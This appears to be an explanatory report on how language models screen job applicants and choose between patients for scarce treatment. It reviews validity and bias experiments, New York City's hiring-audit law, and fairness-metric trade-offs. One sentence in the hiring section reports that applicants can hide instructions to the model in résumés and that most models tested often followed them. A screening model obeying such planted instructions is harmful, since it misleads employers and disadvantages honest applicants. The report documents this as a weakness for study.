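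Finally, the recruiter opens a list, which may show a score, a label such as "strong match" or a few sentences of explanation. If the page shows only the top 20 of 400 applicants and Ines is 21st, the recruiter may never read her application, even though nobody has rejected her. Designers decide whether rejected candidates remain visible and whether the explanation includes the evidence a recruiter would need to disagree. These choices matter because biased recommendations have changed human reviewers' decisions in experiments.

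### When one candidate is clearly better

Testing a résumé screener is difficult because employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Recruiters' choices are an unreliable benchmark because recruiters also make mistakes and have biases. Castleman and colleagues avoided these problems by constructing pairs of résumés in which they knew which candidate was better.

The researchers collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. The models wrote a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications. The researchers created weaker candidates by removing one to three of these and stronger candidates by adding one to three preferred qualifications. To create equally qualified pairs, they reworded a copy of a résumé and gave the two versions different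 names, awards or memberships that suggested the candidate's race and gender. The screener could choose either candidate or abstain by declaring them equally qualified.

The tests measure two kinds of validity. Criterion validity requires relevant qualifications to affect the decision, and discriminant validity requires irrelevant characteristics to have no effect:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the screener picks the better candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

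discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the screener abstains ÷ all equal pairs

Here, one candidate is "better" than another only if they have every relevant qualification the other has and at least one more. If Ines competes against someone with the same record who also knows Docker, the other candidate is better. If her rival knows Docker but, unlike Ines, has never written an automated test, neither is better by this definition, because ranking them would require deciding how much each skill is worth. The experiment therefore covers only comparisons on which employers with different values should agree. A screener that fails these is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones, but one that passes may still weigh competing strengths badly.

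The table gives the results for the nine models. The first number in each pair is for résumés written by Claude, and the second for résumés written by Gemini. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification differs | Criterion validity, three differ | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.96 |
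| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 |

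Tossing a coin would give a criterion validity of 0.5. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.93 when candidates differed by one qualification, and most scored above 0.95 when they differed by three. Larger and newer models generally did better, so models released since these tests may score higher. Castleman and colleagues expect small differences to be common among applicants for competitive jobs, so the first column, which shows the results for one qualification, is more important.

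Llama 3.3 70B abstained too often. In software jobs it correctly rated equal candidates as equal 96 per cent of the time, but it also rated many unequal candidates as equal, and these abstentions made up 94 per cent of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, chose too readily. It abstained on only 18 per cent of the equal pairs, and in software jobs it picked the weaker candidate in about one unequal pair in seven. In their written explanations, some models rated two candidates' qualifications as equal but chose one for "better formatting", although the résumés looked much alike.

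Castleman and colleagues argue that screeners should abstain when in doubt, because an unnecessary review does less harm than rejecting a qualified person. This argument holds if someone reviews the undecided cases. If the system breaks ties by date of application, or lists undecided candidates below the clear winners, abstention can hurt the better candidate almost as much as a wrong choice.

The scores probably overstate how well the models perform. Criterion validity fell by an average of 0.06 on a broader range of occupations, and by 0.09 on real, anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.72 on the original software jobs to 0.43 on the real résumés. The models judged differences in education slightly better than differences in soft skills such as curiosity (0.85 against 0.81), probably because almost anyone can claim to be curious on a résumé.

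### The same qualifications, presented differently

Two people with identical qualifications may describe them very differently. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much such differences affect screening by large language models. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé. One used bullet points, another padded the same facts with extra words, a third turned them into paragraphs, a fourth had the polished tone of AI writing, and the last had the jumbled layout that file conversion can produce. A program checked that no version gained or lost a relevant qualification.

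Six small, freely downloadable models scored each résumé separately, and the candidate with the higher score won. Changing only the presentation altered between 28.5 and 45.6 per cent of the outcomes, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the stronger candidate first most often, 78.1 per cent of the time, but 29.6 per cent of its outcomes still changed. For programs that simply matched words, only 4 or 5 per cent of outcomes changed, partly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the same key phrases. This stability was of little use because these programs put the stronger candidate first less than half the time.

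A new layout sometimes corrected a bad decision, so these percentages are not error rates. A fifth of the comparisons were between candidates at the same level of competence, where a tiny change in either score can reverse the order. The largest of these models is also much smaller than those that leading companies now sell. The experiment gives good reason to test a commercial screener for the same weakness, but it can't show how severe the weakness would be.

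AI polish matters more as applicants use language models to help write their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang reported in 2025 that models favour AI-written résumés, especially those written by the model doing the screening. An applicant might gain an advantage by guessing which model the employer uses. Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini were not consistently more accurate on résumés they had written themselves. The two results are compatible because both résumés in each of Castleman and colleagues' pairs came from the same model, so their test could not detect a preference for AI writing over human writing.

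Whether good presentation should count depends on the job. An employer hiring a press officer has reason to reward a well-written résumé, provided the applicant wrote it. An employer hiring a wind turbine technician has much less reason to, and doing so may mean choosing the applicant with the better writing software.

The format of the question also affects the model's answer. Roy and colleagues built 210 résumés for jobs in India and had their four models judge them in six formats. When the models compared two résumés side by side, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger one less than half the time when it came first. Employers could run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory answers as ties, although this doubles the number of comparisons.

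Scoring résumés one at a time avoids the problem of order and usually detects more differences than a yes-or-no decision does. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the base résumé an average of 72.0 points. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But when asked only for a recommendation, the model shortlisted all three versions every time.

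A checklist is easier for a recruiter to verify, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. MiniMax-M3 detected a missing required qualification only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in their résumés. Most of the models often followed these instructions unless the system clearly marked the résumé as material to assess.

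### Do some names get more callbacks?

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications that differ in the applicant's name. In the largest American experiment of this kind, published in 2022 as *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The callback gap, the difference between the rates at which two groups advance to the next stage, was about 2.1 percentage points.

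Companies varied widely around this average. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had almost the same average chance of hearing back, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

This experiment is the usual human baseline for tests of software, but software may have rejected some applicants before a person saw them, because the researchers applied through the companies' own websites and recorded whether anyone got in touch. Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between companies, since the gaps varied little with which outside firm ran the hiring website. This doesn't settle whether software contributed to the overall gap.

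Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the experiment for 14 language models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real American job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. The model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A separate comparison of 13 of the models varied gender in the same way.

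The table shows the callback gaps for eight of them, in percentage points. A positive number means White or male applicants had a higher callback rate, and "n.s." marks gaps that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
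| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the human gap of 1.6 points, a figure they attribute to Kline and colleagues and describe as the gap within employers and occupations. But the original experiment's main result was 2.1 points, which would make the model's gap about the same as the employers'.

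Gaps of the same size in percentage points can also represent different relative disadvantages. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91 per cent of applicants, so a gap of 2.12 points means that it rejected about 10 per cent of applicants with Black-coded names and 8 per cent of those with White-coded names. A Black-coded name raised the risk of rejection by roughly a quarter but lowered the chance of a callback by only about 2 per cent. At the companies, where most applicants heard nothing, a gap of the same size meant that White applicants were about 9 per cent more likely to get a callback.

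None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine significantly favoured Black-coded ones, and seven still did after the researchers corrected for testing so many models. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers reduced an earlier bias during the later stages of training and sometimes overcorrected. This is plausible, but they did not test how training affects the gap, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. Release date can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B came out four months apart and differ by almost three points.

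Other experiments have produced similar results. When Castleman and colleagues had models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models generally picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Roy and colleagues found no significant average effect when they compared Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes and tribes to other surnames. Some individual scores differed sharply, as when GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé 55 points with one surname and 78 with another. But these examples are extremes picked afterwards from many comparisons, so they may reflect random variation more than caste.

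Hiring products differ from these experiments in several ways. Gao and colleagues' models received the company, job title, location and date of each posting, but no description of the work, so they could not check a profile against the employer's requirements. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it. A vendor such as Workday, which faces a discrimination lawsuit over its screening software, can add its own parsing, instructions and scoring, and can hide names from the model. The experiments also set no limit on approvals, and the models approved between 13 and 91 per cent of applicants, whereas a company with ten interview slots has to rank them.

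Tests that change only the name also miss discrimination based on other information in the résumé. If a screener deducts points for career breaks, and more women than men take them, it can disadvantage women even if it never reads a name. A test that puts men's and women's names on the same work history would not detect this, so an auditor has to look at what happens to real applicants.

### New York City's bias audits

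New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to publish a summary. The law took effect in July 2023.

The main calculation is simple. Suppose that 200 men and 150 women apply, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 33 of the women:

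selection rate for men = 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

selection rate for women = 33 ÷ 150 = 22%

impact ratio = 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73

The usual benchmark is four-fifths, or 0.80, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, a lower ratio is a sign that a procedure may harm a group. The tool in the example falls short at 0.73. But New York's law sets no minimum, so the employer may publish the ratio and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

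The ratio can be misleading in small samples. If the tool had advanced three more women, their selection rate would have been 24 per cent and the ratio exactly 0.80. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the example about 9 per cent of the time.

Results can meet the four-fifths benchmark even when a large sample gives clear evidence of discrimination. The ratio between Black and White applicants was about 0.92 for the companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment and about 0.98 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Both ratios meet the benchmark, although the researchers had shown that the names themselves made a difference. In Gao and colleagues' results, the only ratio below 0.80 is the one for men under Claude 3 Haiku, which preferred women and gave men a ratio of about 0.79.

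For tools that produce scores, the city's rules have auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's actual cut-off. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score in the top half, the published audit would show an impact ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, which the audit would not show.

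The required categories leave out age and disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still produce good ratios for sex and race. The ratios also don't show whether the tool finds good candidates. A tool that selected people at random would usually do well in a large audit. But if it selected only on a necessary qualification, it could do badly if women were less likely than men to have it. An employer would need something like Castleman and colleagues' tests to tell whether its tool responds to the right qualifications.

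The four-fifths benchmark may also lose its federal backing. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, submitted a rule for White House review on 16 October 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines. Those parts probably include the advice on identifying harm to a group. Employers could still face disparate impact claims, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act itself. Such claims can establish, without proof of intent, that a practice that disadvantages a protected group is discriminatory.

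In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces New York's law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked compliance. They reviewed 32 companies that the agency had looked at and, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one.

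Enforcement is difficult partly because the agency depends on employers to reveal that they use the tools. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency struggled to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt also describe incomplete records and few investigations that the agency began itself. The agency has since promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

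## What do language models decide when patients compete for one treatment?

Researchers have described two invented patients to language models, in a sentence or two each, and asked which should get the only available kidney. None of these experiments documents a hospital that lets a language model allocate organs. The descriptions leave out blood type, antibodies and logistics, which affect real kidney offers, so the experiments show how models make the value judgement without most of the medical information. The results could still matter in practice, because doctors and patients already consult language models and may ask them who should come first.

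### Two patients, one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had faced the same choices in three earlier studies. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. In the first experiment, each patient had an age (18, 32, 55 or 90), a number of daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis (0 to 2) and a number of child dependents (0 to 2). Nine of the 14 pairs of patients differed in one attribute and five in several. The researchers told the models that the operation almost always succeeds and that the patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times.

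When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models also matched the human majority in choosing the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. But in all three pairs that differed only in dependents, the patient with fewer was described first. Swapping the order changed which patient Claude usually chose in 5 of the 14 pairs, and in all 5 the patients had different numbers of dependents. Claude's apparent preference for patients with fewer dependents may therefore partly reflect the order of the descriptions.

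In another pair, a 32-year-old with two children competed with an 18-year-old who had none, and neither patient drank. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B chose the 18-year-old every time, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent 97 per cent of the time. If a hospital relied on one of these models, its choice of supplier would also determine its policy on parents.

People also disagreed with each other. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31 per cent of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.24 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the models' answers. For the models, "majority" appears to mean the model's own most common answer, because only that reading reproduces nearly all of their percentages from the published answers for each pair. A low figure therefore shows that a model answers each pair consistently, even if it always chooses the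 patient whom fewer people chose.

It can be reasonable for a model to give the same answer to the same case every time. A published allocation rule does so too, and few patients would want their chances to depend on which doctor was on duty. But Dickerson and colleagues worry that a model's single, consistent answer hides how much reasonable people disagree, which gives whoever receives it less reason to question it.

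### When one attribute decides everything

The second experiment tested how models combine attributes. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problems or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes make eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The researchers ran each model 30 times and compared the results with the choices of 289 people. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but many models did the reverse.

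Some models also let one attribute settle almost every case. Suppose that patients are scored, with youth worth 5 points, light drinking 4 and the absence of cancer 3. A young heavy drinker without cancer (8 points) beats an old light drinker without cancer (7), but the same old patient beats a young heavy drinker with cancer (5). People's choices followed roughly this pattern, since they favoured youth but let other attributes outweigh it. If youth is worth 10 points instead, the other two attributes can't outweigh it even together. Such an ordering is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

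DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close to a lexicographic preference for the young, in which other factors only break ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B came close to the same kind of preference for light drinkers. Such an ordering can be a reasonable policy, as with New York's colour bands for ventilators. But the Task Force chose its priority openly and explained it, whereas the models' priorities could change with the set-up of the test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first when each question came in a new conversation.

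The third experiment used pairs designed to divide people, alongside easy ones in which one patient was better in every respect. The models matched people on the easy pairs, where more than 90 per cent of people typically agreed. On several of the divisive pairs, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and the hours a patient could work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. Having children also offset a patient's criminal record less in the models' choices than in people's.

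### Do models flip a coin when they can?

To test for indecision, Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a third option, "Flip a coin". People used it across most of the pairs. The models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, stayed well below the human rate. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. In the hiring tests, by contrast, Llama 3.3 70B declared too many ties.

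The researchers then fine-tuned four models, which means they trained existing models further on a small set of examples. They used the decisions of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs, training the models on 30 of each person's decisions and testing them on the other 10. The accuracy of Qwen-3-14B rose from 58.03 to 76.67 per cent with two options, and from 45.23 to 65.83 per cent with the coin as a third option. A decision tree, a much simpler program that asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, was trained on the same data and scored 77.56 per cent with two options and 64.40 per cent with three. The language model's wider knowledge therefore brought almost no advantage on this task.

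Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but mostly in cases where people had not. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases in which people were undecided.

Some of this error is unavoidable. If 75 out of 100 people would choose patient A, a model with no information about who is answering can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Different people may also hesitate over different pairs. But each person's choices do follow patterns. A small neural network trained on 20 of one person's decisions predicted that person's other choices with 82.44 per cent accuracy on average. GPT-4o's accuracy was 57.19 per cent when its instructions included the same 20 decisions as examples, slightly lower than without them.

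### Blaming a patient without penalising them

Newer models behave quite differently when two patients differ only in that one may have contributed to the illness. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven of them ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 19 configurations. The human answers came from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

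Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. In one scenario, A gets the kidney because of B's behaviour, and participants rate how responsible B is. In the other, participants choose who gets the kidney. This scenario leaves out diet, and B has given up the habit, is unlikely to relapse, and has the same life expectancy and chance of recovery as A.

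| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behaviour? (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is B responsible for the organ failure? (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Is B responsible for missing the transplant? (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Would it be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour? (1–7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| If A gets the kidney for this reason, is that B's own fault? (1–7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |
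| Share who would decide randomly | about 29% | 83% |

The models and people almost completely agreed that B was responsible for the behaviour, but they disagreed about whether A should therefore get the kidney. Of the human participants, 67.6 per cent gave it to A. Models with reasoning switched on did so in only 9.4 per cent of cases, and models without it in 24.7 per cent. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of cases, compared with 3.2 per cent of people.

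What B had known also affected the models' answers much more than people's. On a seven-point scale, the models' average rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 if B knew the risk to 2.08 if B had no easy way of finding out. The human averages varied by no more than 0.41 points across the same conditions. The models' ratings were about as low for patients who had received false reassurance, whether from a person or an AI system.

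Hosseini and colleagues argue that reasoning widens the gap between judgement and allocation. Their evidence is stronger for the change in judgements than for the change in allocations. With reasoning switched on, the models rated B about half a point more responsible for missing the transplant, on the five-point scale. Random allocation rose from 81.5 to 88.0 per cent, but mainly because two models chose A less often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of choosing A fell from 32.8 to 1.7 per cent, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 58.9 to 46.1 per cent. The other five already chose A in at most 5 per cent of cases, so their rates had little room to fall.

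The researchers also examined the written reasoning of five models. Of the 279 answers that rated B highly responsible but still allocated the kidney at random, 97 per cent mentioned that responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. This suggests that the models had not simply overlooked B's behaviour. It is weaker evidence of a settled principle, because a written explanation may not reveal what produced the choice, and the researchers sorted the answers with a fairly crude keyword search. The share of random allocations fell from 83 to 64 per cent when the models answered each question separately, with no earlier scenarios or answers in the conversation.

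### Why do some models decide and others draw lots?

The models hardly ever flipped a coin in one experiment but left most decisions to chance in the other. The wording of the random option explains little of this difference. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their test on five models, giving that option different names. The models chose it 79.3 per cent of the time when it was called "decide randomly", 73.5 per cent when it was called "flip a coin" and 59.1 per cent even when it was called "decline to choose".

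The more important differences lie in what the researchers told the models about the patients.

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the patients | Age, drinking, dependents or a mixture | One past harmful behaviour |
| Medical prospects | Not stated to be equal | Stated to be equal |
| Random option | "Flip a coin" | "Decide randomly" |
| Models | Mostly 2024 and early 2025 | Mostly late 2025 and 2026 |
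| Result | Models rarely used the random option | Models used it in 83% of cases |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models decide readily when patients differ in something commonly thought relevant, such as age, but draw lots when the only difference is blame. Most of the evidence fits this, but three of Dickerson and colleagues' pairs also differed only in drinking, and there the models usually chose the lighter drinker. This is probably because drinking can suggest a worse medical outlook, a possibility that Hosseini and colleagues' instructions ruled out. When the earlier models saw each question in a new conversation, three of them did start flipping coins, but only for pairs that differed in drinking alone.

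Hosseini and colleagues' results for hip replacements support the same conclusion. In these cases, smoking raised the risk of infection and slow healing after surgery but did not cause the illness. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the operation to the non-smoker 85 per cent of the time, although it had always chosen randomly between the kidney patients. But most models still chose randomly in the hip cases, and the average change across models was not statistically significant.

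Changes in the models may also explain part of the difference. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both experiments, and it was the most sensitive to the wording of the third option. Researchers could test this by giving the newer models the older pairs, once with equal prospects stated and once without.

### Is it a mistake to disagree with the majority?

Both groups of researchers measure models against what most people choose, but most people may be wrong. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets treatment. New York's protocol would have the triage committee draw lots between two adults in the same priority band, whatever their habits. So in the scenario with equal prospects, most of the models, unlike most people, did what an official rule for ventilators requires. The same protocol rules out old age as a criterion, yet both models and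 people favoured younger kidney patients.

The human answers are also a narrow benchmark, because they come mainly from educated people in Western countries, and other populations might weigh blame or dependents differently. Still, public opinion should carry some weight in setting the rules, since the public supplies the donor organs and lives with the results. Disagreement between models and people is best treated as a reason to ask for a justification. This leaves open whether a system should learn its rule from public preferences at all.

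The models' choices can depend on which patient is described first, or on whether the previous question is still in the conversation. No theory of fair allocation treats either as relevant to a patient's claim, so a hospital can test for these faults without first deciding whether age or blame should count.

Agreement among models doesn't settle what is fair either. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models tested ranked justice above the other principles of medical ethics, but mostly interpreted it as equal distribution rather than distribution according to need. Suppose a clinic has ten doses of a drug and two patients, one who needs eight doses to survive and one who needs two. Giving each patient five is equal, but the first dies and the second has three more than needed.

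### Six personas and 32 ventilators

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) used his program, ADEPT, to stage debates between personas, which are characters that a language model plays from written descriptions of their principles and ways of arguing. In the test case, an invented English health region has 32 ventilators for 58 eligible patients and must adopt one of four rules for allocating them. OpenAI's o3 model played all six panel members, who gave opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret.

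Zohny ran the debate twice. Both panels included a disability-rights advocate, an intensive care nurse, a virtue ethicist (who judges actions by the character they express) and a consequentialist (who judges them by their results). The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. The second had a deontologist (who reasons from duties) and a legal adviser instead.

| Rule | First panel | Second panel |
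|---|---|---|
| Rank by prognosis, reassess after 48 hours and allow withdrawal | 2 votes | 0 |
| Rank by prognosis, with a weighted lottery to break ties | 4 | 4 |
| Rank by first prognosis and never withdraw for another patient | 0 | 2 |
| Rank by prognosis, with extra points for essential workers | 0 | 0 |

The same rule won both times by four votes to two. It ranks patients mainly by prognosis and uses a lottery, which favours people from deprived areas and health service staff, only to break ties for the last ventilator. But the coalition behind the rule changed, and three of the four personas who sat on both panels switched their votes. The nurse and the consequentialist stopped supporting the withdrawal of ventilators after the legal adviser argued that no English legal authority supported taking a ventilator from one patient solely to give it to another. The virtue ethicist moved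 to the rule that forbids such withdrawals, arguing that connecting a patient to a ventilator creates a promise of care.

Zohny takes this as evidence that the choice of perspectives can materially change the outcome. The votes support a narrower claim, that the choice may change who backs a rule and why. Even this is uncertain, because he ran only one debate per panel and the model's answers vary from run to run, so repeating the first debate with the same personas might also have shifted some votes.

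The personas' figures need checking too. In the first debate, the consequentialist estimated that allowing withdrawal would save six to nine more people. In the second, the same persona estimated that forgoing withdrawal would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2 per cent, and argued that greater public trust, fewer lawsuits and less trauma among staff would outweigh this loss. The facts of the scenario had not changed, so at least one of these estimates is unreliable.

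An ethics committee could still use such debates to find objections it had overlooked, as long as it checked the legal and medical claims. It would also have to consider options that were not on the ballot. In the first debate, the disability-rights advocate proposed making a lottery the main method of allocation, but the panel could not vote for that because it was not one of the four rules.

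## If people disagree about fairness, whose values can a system apply?

Zohny limited what his panel could decide by choosing its options, and whoever sets the weights in an allocation system has similar power. Developers can't avoid taking sides by accepting any rule that scores well on a fairness metric, a number that compares how a system treats different groups. They still have to choose the metric, because researchers have proposed dozens and a system usually can't satisfy all the popular ones at once.

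### Can a fairness metric settle the dispute?

The conflict between metrics became widely known through COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally reliable for both must produce unequal error rates.

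Her proof uses an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In hiring, p is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who are suitable for the job. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of those the screener advances who are suitable. FNR (false negative rate) is the share of suitable applicants the screener rejects. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it advances.

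Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second are suitable. In both groups, 80% of the applicants the screener selects are suitable (a PPV of 0.8), and it rejects 20% of the suitable applicants (an FNR of 0.2).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants advanced | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 100 | 40 |
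| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 40 ÷ 800 = 0.05 |
| Share of all applicants advanced | 50% | 20% |

The identity gives the same rates: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group 2. The employer could raise the second rate to 0.20 by advancing 160 unsuitable people from group 2 instead of 40, but then only half of the people advanced from that group would be suitable. As long as the base rates differ and the screener advances some unsuitable people, at least one of the three measures has to differ between the groups.

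Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that estimate probabilities, using three conditions. In each group, 70 per cent of the people given a 70 per cent chance of being suitable should be suitable, and likewise for every other score. Suitable people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unsuitable people. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the same proportion of each group is suitable. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so an employer can't avoid the conflict by going back to human recruiters.

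An employer therefore has to decide which differences between groups to accept. A manager could call the screener in the example fair because suitable applicants in either group have an 80 per cent chance of advancing. An auditor who compared selection rates, as New York City's law requires, would find an impact ratio of 0.40, half the usual benchmark. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a natural goal in employment, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify when predicting crime.

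The theorems do not show that one group of applicants is less suitable. The base rate depends on what the employer means by "suitable", and if that means high ratings from managers, biased managers will produce a biased base rate. Employers also can't calculate a false negative rate without knowing how rejected applicants would have done, and even *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had outcome data only for applicants whom the firm had interviewed. Selection rates don't require this information, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, so they are easier to audit, but that doesn't make them more important.

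Unequal error rates are not always unfair. A defendant may lose his freedom because of a false positive, whereas in hiring a false positive gives an unsuitable applicant an interview. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people who each carry a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program that reads the labels makes the best possible predictions and treats everyone alike, but its error rates can differ between two rooms of people who hold different coins. Hedden concludes that most of the statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness. In a reply on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, critics accept this for some systems but argue that the criteria may still be necessary for many now in use.

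Small differences in base rates also leave more room for compromise than the theorems might suggest. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if the measures need to be only roughly equal. Suppose that 45 per cent of group 2 are suitable instead of 20 per cent. With a PPV of 0.78 and an FNR of 0.18, the group's false positive rate is about 0.19, so all three measures are within two percentage points of group 1's. In experiments on five real datasets, they found that such compromises can be easier when there are fewer places to fill. But this equality can mean little, because a screener that advances hardly anyone has a false positive rate near zero in every group while rejecting nearly all the suitable applicants.

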